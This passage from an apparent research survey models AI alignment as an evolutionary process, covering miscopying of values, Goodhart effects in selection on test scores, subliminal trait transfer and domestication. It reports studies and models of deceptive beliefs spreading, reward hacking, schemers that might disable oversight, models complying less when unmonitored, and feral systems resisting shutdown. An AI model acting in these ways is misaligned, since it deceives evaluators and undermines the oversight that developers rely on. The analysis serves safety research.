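A model with a single μ has to average over these events. If developers replace their models once a year, at different times, and one replacement in ten loses the parent's values, the average rate is about 2.5 percent per quarter. Like the selection coefficient, μ can be interpreted only if the length of a generation is given.

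### The balance between selection and miscopying

Start with the favourable case, in which customers prefer aligned agents. Let aligned agents have a fitness of 1 and misaligned agents a fitness of $1-s$. A fraction μ of the successors of aligned agents is misaligned, and misaligned agents have only misaligned successors. If $x$ is the aligned share, average fitness is $1 - s(1-x)$ and the next generation's share is

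$$x' = \frac{x(1-\mu)}{1-s(1-x)}$$

The share stops changing when $x' = x$. Unless $x$ is zero, this requires $s(1-x) = \mu$, so the misaligned share at equilibrium is

$$1-x = \frac{\mu}{s}$$

With a 5 percent fitness disadvantage and 1 percent miscopying, the misaligned share settles at 20 percent, where miscopying replaces the misaligned agents that selection removes in each generation. Biologists call this mutation–selection balance. A population that starts fully aligned is 11 percent misaligned after 17 generations and 18 percent after 50. Fifty generations take 12.5 to 50 years with Lo and Zhao's cycle lengths.

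In the formula, either halving μ or doubling the fitness disadvantage $s$ to 10 percent cuts the misaligned share to 10 percent. If customers prefer aligned agents only mildly, with $s$ = 2 percent, half the population is misaligned. When μ reaches $s$, aligned agents disappear, even though customers still prefer them.

If developers also restore alignment in 1 percent of the successors of misaligned agents, a miscopying rate of 6 percent no longer eliminates the aligned type, and about 28 percent of agents remain aligned.

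When alignment lowers fitness, selection and miscopying both reduce the aligned share, and the only equilibrium is zero. In the earlier example, aligned agents started at 90 percent of the population with a 5 percent handicap and took 43 generations to fall to half of the population. Adding 1 percent miscopying shortens this to about 24. Although μ is only a fifth of $s$, miscopying lowers the aligned share by 0.9 percentage points in the first generation and selection lowers it by 0.5, because selection is weak when nearly all agents are aligned and miscopying is strongest then.

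Human rewards therefore have to more than offset the yield that agents lose by being aligned. Suppose that loss is 10 percent of normal yield, rewards are perfectly targeted and there are no shocks. A reward of 10 percent of normal yield then makes the two types equally fit, and a 1 percent miscopying rate slowly eliminates the aligned type. The aligned type survives only if the reward exceeds about 11 percent, and holding the misaligned share to 5 percent requires a reward of 35 percent.

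### The error threshold and survival of the flattest

The point at which miscopying overwhelms selection is a simple case of the error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen identified in 1971 for long genomes. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain it through a type's replacement rate, its fitness multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that are copied correctly:

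$$\text{replacement rate} = w(1-\mu)$$

A fitter type persists only while its replacement rate exceeds the other type's. In the two-type model, the aligned type's rate is $1-\mu$ and the misaligned type's is $1-s$, so the condition for the aligned type to persist is again $\mu < s$.

Eigen's genomes had many sites, any of which could mutate. If alignment likewise consists of $L$ separate dispositions, each lost with probability $\epsilon$ per generation, and losing any one reduces fitness by the full difference, the condition becomes $(1-\epsilon)^L > 1-s$. With 50 dispositions and $s$ = 5 percent, developers have to keep the error rate for each below about 0.1 percent. Values made up of more dispositions are harder to preserve at the same error rate.

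The misaligned share climbs steadily towards the threshold, from 20 percent at μ = 1 percent to 80 percent at 4 percent. Crossing the threshold does not itself make the population shrink. Bull and colleagues distinguish the loss of the fittest type, which depends on relative replacement rates, from extinction, which depends on absolute ones. The number of AI agents could grow quickly while the misaligned share rises.

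The balance does not exist in a population of a few lineages. Bull and colleagues note that it requires the population size times μ to be well above 1, and five lineages with 1 percent miscopying give 0.05. A misaligned lineage then appears about once in 20 generations and usually disappears, but if it has a 5 percent handicap, it has a 16 percent chance of taking over by the fixation formula given earlier. So the population stays fully aligned for roughly 120 generations on average and then switches to fully misaligned, instead of settling at 20 percent misaligned.

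Replacement rates also explain how a less fit type can outgrow a fitter one. Suppose one aligned model has a fitness of 1.10, but customers' fine-tuning destroys its values in 15 percent of successors. Another has a fitness of 1.00 and loses its values in only 2 percent. Their replacement rates are 0.935 and 0.98, so the second model's line gains about 5 percent on the first in every generation, although one generation's sales would suggest the opposite.

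Biologists call this survival of the flattest, after a picture in which fitness is the height of a landscape and mutation moves offspring sideways. Harris gives a formula for a single peak. Let $f_{\max}$ be its height, $\omega$ its width, $\sigma$ the typical size of a mutation, $d$ the number of directions in which offspring can vary, and $\theta = \sigma^2/\omega^2$. The long-run growth factor of a population on the peak is

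$$f_{\max}\left(\frac{2}{2+\theta+\sqrt{\theta^2+4\theta}}\right)^{d/2}$$

For example, one peak could have height 1.2 and be narrow ($\sigma/\omega$ = 0.3), while another has height 1.0 and is three times as wide. With two directions of variation, their growth factors are 0.89 and 0.90, so the lower peak has a slight advantage. With ten directions, the growth factors are 0.27 and 0.61.

The effect has support outside the mathematics. According to *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, the biologist Claus Wilke and colleagues bred pairs of self-copying computer programs from a common ancestor, one adapted to a low mutation rate and the other to a high one. The first was fitter, but the second won when the mutation rate in their contests was high enough. *Critical Mutation Rate has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* lists further cases in simulated RNA and in RNA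 viruses, and reports that the fitter type loses at much lower mutation rates when populations are small. If that carries over to AI, a market with a few model families would favour robust behaviour at lower miscopying rates than a market with thousands. However, no experiment had yet demonstrated the threshold itself when Bull and colleagues wrote.

Flatness does not favour any particular values. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) shows in a simplified model that the error threshold is the point where the mutant type's selection coefficient against the original reaches zero, so crossing it amounts to ordinary selection for a more robust type. The two-type model assumes that the misaligned type is the robust one, because its miscopied successors are still misaligned. This is plausible, since there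 are probably more ways to disregard people's interests than to serve them, but how well it holds depends on how training alters models.

### How faithfully training passes on values

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They kept only completions made up of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of them, starting from the same model as the teacher. The student then named the teacher's animal as its favourite more often than a control student trained on an ordinary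 model's numbers.

The experiments also tested preferences for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump, a student built on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned him in about 78 percent of its answers, against 0.06 percent for the control. A statistical classifier could hardly tell a teacher's numbers from a control's, so inspecting the data would not have revealed the trait. But some animals became less popular after training, chess game continuations transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did, and one model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used numbers from an unrelated visual task, and one model's rate of choosing the target animal rose from 30.5 to 40.4 percent.

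Whether traits pass only between closely related models matters for a population model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied how much teacher and student had in common, using models with 160 million parameters. When both were the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any control, typically by 35 percentage points. When they shared their initial random weights but had seen the training data in a different order, 47 percent did, typically by 6 points. When they shared neither initial weights nor data order, 19 percent did, typically by 0.8 points. Transfer between unrelated models is thus possible but usually slight. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the Qwen and OLMo families in either direction.

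Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the channel is stable even within a family. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. In their experiments, transfer peaked at intermediate sizes of that set and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on context. A student trained with Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers when the same instruction was present, but in only 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer in one small model when they trained all its weights, so "artifact" may be too strong, but in both results the size of the effect depends on details of training.

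Because of subliminal learning, a model inherits its teacher's values, good and bad, more faithfully than a reader of the training data would expect. A developer that distils its new model from its own previous one is the most likely to pass on traits that nobody checked, including alignment. A rival that distils from the same model probably gets its skills and little else, which makes it harder for values to hitchhike on skills between model families. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates the effect of the teacher from that of the data and finds that the teacher determines the direction of the transfer while the data determine its size. A misaligned teacher can pass on misalignment through harmless data.

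Fine-tuned models, by contrast, often lose values that their parent had. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the safety behaviour of two open models, although it was not meant to change their values. Training on harmful examples weakened it more.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations. Safety training may affect only the first few words of an answer or only a small fraction of the weights, or the much larger body of pretraining may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues instead that benign fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to refusals, and that this also explains why developers can recover the lost alignment. If recovery is easy, the repair rate in the balance above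 could be substantial, provided someone notices the loss.

Drift is hard to detect at the rates that matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on medical advice, with the harmful share varied from 0% to 100%. Harmful advice shifted the models far more than correct advice did, but mostly in particular dimensions, so a single overall score would have missed the change. The paper proposes comparing two samples of the same model to measure how much apparent drift is noise, and reporting with every finding of "no change" how large a change could have gone undetected.

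Estimates of the miscopying rate μ need the same care. If a researcher examines 100 independent successors and finds that all kept their parents' values, the 95 percent confidence interval for μ still runs from zero to about 3 percent. With a 5 percent fitness difference, the equilibrium misaligned share could then be anywhere between zero and 60 percent. No lineage of commercial models has had close to 100 independent successors. The fine-tuning experiments also measure how much a behaviour weakens, not the probability that a successor counts as misaligned, and converting one into the other requires the researcher to choose a cut-off.

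### Successors that AI systems design

Mutation–selection balance assumes that a small set of types recurs, so that a population can settle into fixed proportions. AI systems that write their own successors may produce programs that appear only once. Harris therefore replaces the set of types with an infinite tree. The first program is the root, each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design, and the program's code determines the probability of each branch. A program's fitness is still the compute that humans allocate to it.

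In this setting, a program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how many descendants it will have in later generations. For example, program X has a fitness of 1.5 and designs successors that all have a fitness of 1.0, while program Y has a fitness of 0.8 but its successors all have a fitness of 1.2. X has more descendants than Y for the first four generations, after which Y has more.

Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. Let $Z_n(t)$ be the total amount of compute running descendants of program $n$ after $t$ generations, starting from one unit. The exponent is

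$$g_n = \lim_{t\to\infty} Z_n(t)^{1/t}$$

or the average factor by which the lineage grows per generation. It is 1.0 for X and 1.2 for Y. Within each generation, the calculation takes the ordinary average of the descendants' fitness; across generations, it takes the geometric mean of those averages. The limit need not exist if growth keeps alternating between longer and longer good and bad periods, so Harris also defines an upper and a lower version.

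A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. Each design step therefore either preserves a lineage's exponent or lowers it. In Harris's example, a root program of fitness 1 has two possible successors, with fitness 1.5 and 0.5, and the fitness steps halve in size each generation. The root's exponent is 2, the limit that its best descendants approach but never reach. The weaker successor's exponent is only 1, and its lineage's share shrinks towards zero. When every exponent exists, only lineages that keep the root's exponent can survive in the long run.

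None of this guarantees improvement, as the earlier case of one successor per program showed. Fitness may fall even when programs have several successors, and sometimes it has to fall before it can rise higher.

Harris's η-locking condition requires every program to have a probability of at least $\eta$ of leaving a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further copies of itself. If this condition holds and fitness has an upper bound, the average fitness of the population converges to $f^*$, the highest fitness that any program in the tree reaches or approaches.

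The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the maximum fitness $f^*$ is 2 and $\eta$ is 1 percent, and take a threshold just below the maximum, such as 1.99. Locked copies with fitness above 1.99 grow by more than that factor every generation, and programs with lower fitness grow more slowly. Unlocked programs with fitness above 1.99 also grow more slowly, by a factor of at most 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, because at least 1 percent of their successors are locked copies. The locked, high-fitness programs therefore outgrow all others, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

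A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that each program have a probability of at least $\eta$ of designing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run geometric mean of average fitness is then at least $\eta f^*$. In the example this bound is only 0.02, and average fitness may oscillate forever.

Locking means that part of the population is copied without errors. This is easier to arrange on computers than in biology, because a developer can keep an old model's weights and go on running them. The frozen copy must also keep its fitness, which is harder to arrange. Harris assigns each program a fixed fitness, whereas customers tend to abandon an old model when a better one appears. His model also excludes communication between AI systems, merging of their code, and designs that respond to what rivals do.

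If fitness has no upper bound, the guarantee fails. New programs can be so much fitter than their predecessors that they outweigh all the locked copies accumulated so far, while almost all of their successors are useless. With $\eta$ at 1 percent, nearly 99 percent of the population can repeatedly have a fitness of zero. Harris proves that average fitness still reaches any given level at some point, because a few programs are extremely fit. He leaves open whether it can also keep returning to low levels.

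Even when fitness reaches its maximum, people benefit only if the fittest programs are good for them. If deceiving evaluators gets a program more compute, the fittest programs may be deceptive. Harris treats a program's usefulness to humans as a random quantity whose average depends on its fitness. If that average varies continuously with fitness, and fitness is bounded, expected usefulness converges to its value at $f^*$. This result fails when a single bad program could cause unlimited harm, because even a vanishing share of such programs could still cause it.

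### Blind, learned and self-directed inheritance

Harris does not calculate how quickly any of this happens, but Lo and Zhao do for a simpler case in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the companion to their main paper. As before, each lineage takes one of two actions with some frequency. A sudden change in the environment then raises the best frequency from 40 to 60 percent, and one individual in 10,000 already acts at the new best frequency. Lo and Zhao compare three forms of inheritance.

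Under Darwinian inheritance, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as the rare, well-suited lineage spreads. Under Lamarckian inheritance (after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that acquired traits pass to offspring), the other lineage also learns, closing 10 percent of the remaining gap in behaviour each generation. Under agent-directed inheritance, it first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case. Lo and Zhao measure progress by the growth the population loses through suboptimal behaviour, averaged over 200,000 simulated histories.

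| Inheritance | Generations until 10% of the loss remains | Until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

With their cycle lengths, reaching the 1 percent mark takes 36 to 145 years in the first case and one and a half to six years with a single variant. Most of the delay under selection comes from the rarity of the suited lineage, which must multiply thousands of times before it affects the average. Learning does not need that lineage. In this example, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8 percent of the gap per generation. Each extra variant helps less than the one before.

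The ranking depends on learning and search moving in the right direction. Lo and Zhao leave out mutation, and every variant in their basic model is an improvement. They then consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The lineage approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and generating more variants only gets it there faster. Selection can still correct the population because the well-suited lineage keeps a growth advantage, but that advantage is small when the wrong target is close to the right one.

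If the evaluator aims at 55 percent instead of 60, for example, the suited lineage's advantage is about 0.5 percent per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it needs roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population, compared with about 114 if the other lineage had never learned and stayed at 40 percent. Learning removes most of the loss within a few generations, so it also removes most of the selection pressure that would have eliminated the rest.

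"Correct" here means whatever behaviour multiplies fastest, which may not be the behaviour people want, so the result can also work in people's favour. If developers train a lineage towards a target that serves people, and the environment rewards something slightly different, the lineage's share of the population falls at the same slow rate. How long the trained values last depends on how far that target is from what the environment rewards, and on whether developers keep training each successor towards it.

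## When selection acts on test results instead of actual alignment

When developers decide whether to keep a model, they rarely know how it will treat the people it affects. They know its benchmark scores, safety evaluations and rater opinions, which measure apparent alignment. Actual alignment may differ, and selection improves it only to the extent that it correlates with these results.

### How much of a better score carries over

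Let $m$ be a model's test score and $v$ its actual alignment, each in standard deviations from the population average, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. Suppose fitness depends on the score alone and average alignment rises in a straight line with the score. The selection term of the Price equation for actual alignment is then

$$\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, v\right) = \rho\,\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, m\right)$$

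If scores follow a normal distribution and a developer keeps the top tenth of agents, the average score rises by about 1.75 standard deviations. Average alignment rises by about 1.40 standard deviations if the correlation $\rho$ between score and actual alignment is 0.8, but by only 0.53 if $\rho$ is 0.3. If better liars score higher, $\rho$ can be negative, in which case selection lowers average alignment.

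The forum post *value dynamics* supports this arithmetic with a small experiment that fine-tuned two open language models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The forecast of how far the kept answers would differ from the full set multiplied the spread of the value among the six answers by its correlation with the judge's preferences, which is essentially a covariance. Across 367 rounds, this product explained about 80 percent of the variation in that difference.

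The forecast used only measurements from the first round and missed a run's final value by 0.12 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.43 for assuming no change. Most of the remaining error arose because the correlation shifted as training changed the answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, this shift was enough to make the value rise in some runs and fall in others.

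### Why the correlation falls over repeated rounds

Selection reduces the differences that a test can measure. Among the top tenth, the variance of the scores is 17 percent of its original value, while the part of actual alignment unrelated to the score varies as much as before. The correlation among the survivors between score and actual alignment is therefore 0.48. If the developer copies the survivors exactly and again keeps the top tenth, actual alignment rises by another 0.73 standard deviations, about half the first gain.

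Animal breeders call this loss the Bulmer effect. Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, calculated it for livestock, where shuffling the parents' genes creates new variation in every generation. If breeders keep the top 5 percent, an initial correlation of 0.8 between estimated and true breeding value settles at 0.70, and the gain per generation falls by 27 percent. If they keep the top 10 percent, the same formulas give a correlation of 0.70 and a gain of 1.04 standard deviations per generation instead of 1.40. Retraining may create more or less new variation than breeding, so these figures are only a rough guide for AI models.

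In both calculations, an extra point on the test still represents as much actual alignment as it did at the start, but it can come to represent less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) summarises four mechanisms for this that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. Selection may favour lucky scores, or it may reach a range where the score no longer follows the goal. Intervening in a system may break the link between the score and the goal, and other people may adapt to the measure in ways that defeat its purpose. These problems don't have to affect every measure.

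A rare trick can quickly break the link between test scores and alignment. Suppose one model in 1,000 recognises the test questions, which raises its score by three standard deviations without improving its alignment. Among all other models, the correlation between score and alignment is still 0.8.

| Models kept | Rise in alignment, no trick | Rise in score, with trick | Rise in alignment, with trick | Survivors using the trick |
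|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.40 | 1.77 | 1.39 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.13 | 2.74 | 2.02 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.69 | 3.69 | 1.98 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.17 | 4.77 | 1.60 | 92% |

When selection keeps fewer than one model in 100, the score keeps rising while actual alignment falls. In the original population, the trick lowers the correlation between score and alignment only from 0.800 to 0.796, so a researcher who validated the test there would find nothing wrong. Keeping one model in 10,000 is equivalent to keeping the top tenth four times in a row, with exact copying each time. Selection this strong is more likely inside a training process, which can compare many thousands of candidate behaviours, than between a handful of companies. Once nearly all survivors use the trick, selection among them raises alignment again, at least until another trick appears.

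According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar pattern in 2023 when they optimised agents against a learned stand-in for human ratings. The stand-in's score kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell. The true score also came from a model, a fixed one that replaced human raters, so applying the result to deployed systems requires a further inference.

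Such failures are examples of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses the correlation between the measure and the goal only as a first check, then examines what happens to the goal as the measure approaches its maximum. The goal may approach its own maximum, stop short of it or fall to its minimum.

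### Eicher's simulation of tests and beliefs

Eicher simulated selection on a test over many generations, with mutation and changing tests. He gives each belief a test signal and a true value, which is its effect on the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value is negative. The test questions activate some of a model's beliefs, and the average signal of those beliefs is the model's score $F$. The model's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of selection. A score advantage of 0.1 multiplies that chance by 1.1 when $\beta$ is 1 and by 4.5 when $\beta$ is 15.

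In the simplest version, signals and values follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Before selection starts, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

or 25 percent at a correlation of zero, 17 percent at 0.5 and 10 percent at 0.8.

Eicher ran 50 simulations for each setting, at first with exact copying. Final test scores stayed around 0.4 whatever the correlation, so they did not show how good the test was. As the correlation rose from zero to 1, the average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40 and the deceptive share fell from 35 percent to zero. The 35 percent exceeds the 25 percent expected at the start because selection on an uninformative test favors any belief with a good signal. Even at a correlation of 0.8, Eicher found variation in the deceptive beliefs that spread through the whole population.

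Stronger selection brought the population to its final state faster but hardly changed that state. The average true value ended between 0.17 and 0.23 for every $\beta$. With exact copying, selection can only change the shares of the models that exist at the start.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters, which he called benign, neutral and deceptive. The deceptive cluster had the same average signal as the benign one, but its average true value was equal in size and opposite in sign. When it supplied 10 percent of the initial beliefs, 32 percent of the final ones were deceptive. This comparison exaggerates the spread of deception, because many beliefs from the neutral cluster, whose average true value is only just above zero, also meet the definition of deceptive. The average true value reached zero when the deceptive cluster supplied 30 percent of the initial beliefs.

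Mutation, which swaps some of a child's beliefs for others from the pool, gave selection new variation to act on. At $\beta = 15$ the average score rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it. With mutation, the mean true value fell from −0.058 at $\beta = 1$ to −0.083 at $\beta = 15$. Eicher treats this as a sign that mutation lets selection support deceptive beliefs. But the fall is only 0.025, which is about one standard error if runs varied as much as they did in one of the earlier three-cluster settings (a standard deviation of 0.125). The evidence is stronger that true value did not improve even though the score was 38 percent higher.

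The last set of simulations changed the tests over time. Adaptive testing dropped redundant questions and added new ones about beliefs that were poorly covered, common in successful models, or linked to bad outcomes. On its own, it lowered the true value by 0.060 and did not significantly change the score. Improving the evaluator, simulated by slowly raising the correlation between signal and value, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered the score by 0.101, and the gain in true value was of borderline significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

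Only the combination of adaptive testing, a better evaluator and mutation clearly helped. It reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised the true value by 0.122, both with adjusted p-values below 0.001. Test fitness did not change significantly (−0.006, p = 0.55), although Eicher's conclusion lists it among the improvements. He did not test the measures in pairs, so two of them might work as well as all three. The combination plausibly worked because a better test has little to select from in a uniform population, and mutation restores the variation.

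The setup is very artificial. Beliefs are separate items that do not interact, every model has the same number of them, all evaluators are alike, and no model acts strategically. A disastrous belief does not harm the model that holds it if the belief tests well. The better evaluator works by assumption, because the program directly raises the correlation that real evaluators would have to find a way to raise. The simulation shows which mechanisms can interact, but its numbers do not apply to any real market.

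### When deception itself earns compute

Deceptive beliefs in Eicher's simulation spread because they happen to score well. Harris considers deception that directly earns a program compute. Each program has a capability and a deception strategy, and its fitness is the sum of what the two contribute:

$$f = f_C + f_D$$

He assumes capability and deception evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. If fitness is bounded and the η-locking condition described earlier holds, the averages of $f_C$ and $f_D$ both converge to their highest reachable values.

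The proof starts from the earlier result that average fitness converges to its reachable maximum under these conditions. Because capability and deception evolve independently, both can reach their maximum together, so the maximum of their sum is the sum of their maxima. Average fitness can approach that total only if average capability and average deception each approach their own maximum.

A small reward for deception is enough to make it spread. Suppose the most capable programs have a fitness of 1.00 when honest, and the best deception strategy adds 0.05. If one program in 1,000 uses that strategy and the rest are honest and equally capable, deceivers make up half the population after about 142 generations, or 35 to 142 years with Lo and Zhao's cycle lengths.

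The quantity maximised in the theorem is deception's contribution to fitness, not necessarily the amount of deception. The fittest strategy could be to exaggerate occasionally, at well-chosen moments. If audits reduce every deceiver's fitness by more than deception raises it, the best strategy is honesty, although the penalties needed for this have to be calculated separately.

The result depends much more on capability and deception being independent than on their contributions being added. If fitness were the product of the two contributions, the best program would still combine both maxima. But suppose a program has to divide its effort, spending a fraction $d$ on deception, and its fitness is $(1-d) + 0.4\sqrt d$. The fittest program then spends only 4 percent of its effort on deception. If deception earned a constant return lower than capability's, the fittest program would not deceive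 at all. A more capable program is probably also a more convincing liar, in which case selection on capability alone would increase deception.

Experiments support the premise that deception can help agents succeed when success depends on people's approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes models optimised to win over simulated audiences in three competitive tasks, including sales and social media. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation and harmful rhetoric.

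Harris suggests allocating compute by performance on well-defined computational tasks instead of by human judgement. He accepts that programs would still find ways to score well without doing the job (reward hacking), but claims that selection would no longer specifically favour deceiving human evaluators.

The distinction between gaming an automatic check and misleading a person is less clear in practice. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) counts 2,243 recorded runs in which an agent passed an automatic check with a hollow implementation, such as tests that execute every line of a program without checking its logic. No person judged that work, but anyone who later relies on it will be misled.

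Objective criteria would also remove the human judgement that can reward alignment. A computer can check a proof, but it is much harder to check automatically whether a debt-collection agent treated debtors fairly. In Lo and Zhao's model, alignment survives only if people can recognise aligned instances and reward them. If a selection rule ignored human judgement and had no other way to recognise aligned instances, they would keep the disadvantage of being aligned but lose the reward. Objective criteria therefore suit work with verifiable results better than the choice between more and less aligned agents. They are also of limited use in a market, where customers decide what to buy by their own judgement.

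### A biased judge

Human judges can also err when nobody tries to deceive them. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025), a student abstract, applies the replicator equation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares two answers and training reinforces the preferred one. Two populations of model instances compete, and each instance gives either an aligned or a misaligned answer. If one answer is aligned and the other misaligned, the judge picks the aligned one, with error rate $\epsilon$. If both are aligned or both misaligned, any bias towards one of the models decides the choice.

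Both populations become aligned when the judge is unbiased or moderately biased. For example, at an error rate of 5 percent, an aligned answer is the better reply for both models even if the judge prefers the second model 70 percent of the time.

The result changes when the bias exceeds the error rate. Suppose the judge picks the first model only 2 percent of the time when both answers are aligned or both are misaligned. Against an aligned rival, the first model then wins 2 percent of comparisons with an aligned answer, but 5 percent with a misaligned one because the judge makes mistakes. Mattsson concludes that the populations reach a stable state in which the first is misaligned and the second is aligned.

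The payoffs do not quite support the claim of stability. Once the first model is misaligned, the second wins 98 percent of comparisons by being misaligned too, compared with 95 percent by staying aligned. The first then does better with aligned answers, the second follows, and the cycle starts again. The populations circle around a point where the first model is aligned about 3 percent of the time and the second about 97 percent. These are also their long-run averages, so Mattsson's conclusion still holds on average. That conclusion assumes the judge is biased only when comparing answers of the same kind. If the bias also affected comparisons between aligned and misaligned answers, the outcome could be different.

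### Several motives behind one record

Even a test that measured behaviour perfectly would leave the reasons for the behaviour open. The behavioural selection model, which comes from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from this point. It asks which patterns of thinking inside an AI system lead to actions during training that cause those same patterns to survive into deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists three kinds of answer:

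- Fitness-seekers want reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake.
- Schemers want influence in deployment as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motives that happen to work in training, such as hardcoding the answers to test cases or flattering the user.

All three motives produce the behaviour that training selects most strongly, including reward hacking wherever it is rewarded, so they have the same fitness. Selection can remove other motives but can't change the proportions among these three. Suppose 60 percent of candidate systems are honest, 30 percent are reward-seekers and 10 percent are schemers, and that honest systems have 10 percent lower fitness because they refuse to exploit faulty tests. After 20 rounds, the honest share is 15 percent, with 63 percent reward-seekers and 21 percent schemers, so there are still three reward-seekers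 for every schemer. That ratio depends on how readily training produces each motive in the first place, and it cannot be inferred from the record of selected behaviour.

In deployment, however, a schemer might disable oversight or try to influence how developers align later models, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue a strategy with no precedent in its training. The post compares this to human motives such as curiosity and the desire for status, which evolution selected in an ancestral environment but which lead people to live very differently today. The post also notes that its model leaves out reflection, which may be the main source of an AI system's motives, and the cultural change that could follow once AI systems communicate more and remember longer.

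Researchers have begun to look for ways to tell such motives apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, the researchers instructed the model to act for one of these parties and kept the runs in which its final action matched that party's wishes. They then rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the party appeared as the model's own goal, and trained on the result. They use these versions to test whether their method can identify the planted motive. Success would be encouraging, but a motive that arises by accident in ordinary training may be less distinct than a planted one.

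More training against bad behaviour can hide it instead of removing it. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that rewarding compliance during reinforcement learning strengthened models' tendency to comply less when nobody was monitoring them.

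## Modelling deliberate selection by people

Developers test models to choose which ones to copy, much as breeders choose which animals and crops to reproduce. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use this comparison to answer Hendrycks. By a common biological criterion, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. People decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, so by this criterion AI is still domesticated.

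Domestication can produce the opposite of the ruthless competitors that Hendrycks expects. People bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and dogs that attacked humans were killed or kept from breeding. This process met all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the distinction between natural and artificial selection is unimportant for those conditions, but they reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits spread. In a population model, the distinction can determine whether a trait's selection coefficient is positive or negative.

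Breeders may also select for traits other than docility. Some bred dogs to fight, and an army that kept only its most lethal AI systems would control their reproduction just as fully, so domesticated AI systems aren't necessarily safe.

Boudry and Friederich also doubt that market competition has to erode safety. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish failures. Pan Am's security lapses before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. But a misaligned agent may harm people who never chose it, unlike a crash that kills the airline's own customers. Nuclear power, their other example, is closer to AI because an accident also harms outsiders. They concede that nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, while AI can go wrong in far more ways.

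A clever AI system might hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. This reply applies better to deliberate scheming than to models of imperfect tests, in which a harmful trait spreads because it scores well, without any agent intending to deceive.

Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion only for AI systems that have gone feral, meaning systems that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money over many generations. They would expect such systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. A rogue actor could set up such a contest, or a developer could release the systems by mistake.

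### The breeder's equation

Whether people can steer a population depends on how strongly their choices change it. Let $S$, the selection differential, be the gap between the average of the parents that a breeder keeps and the average of the whole population. The response $R$, meaning the change in the average from one generation to the next, is

$$R = h^2 S$$

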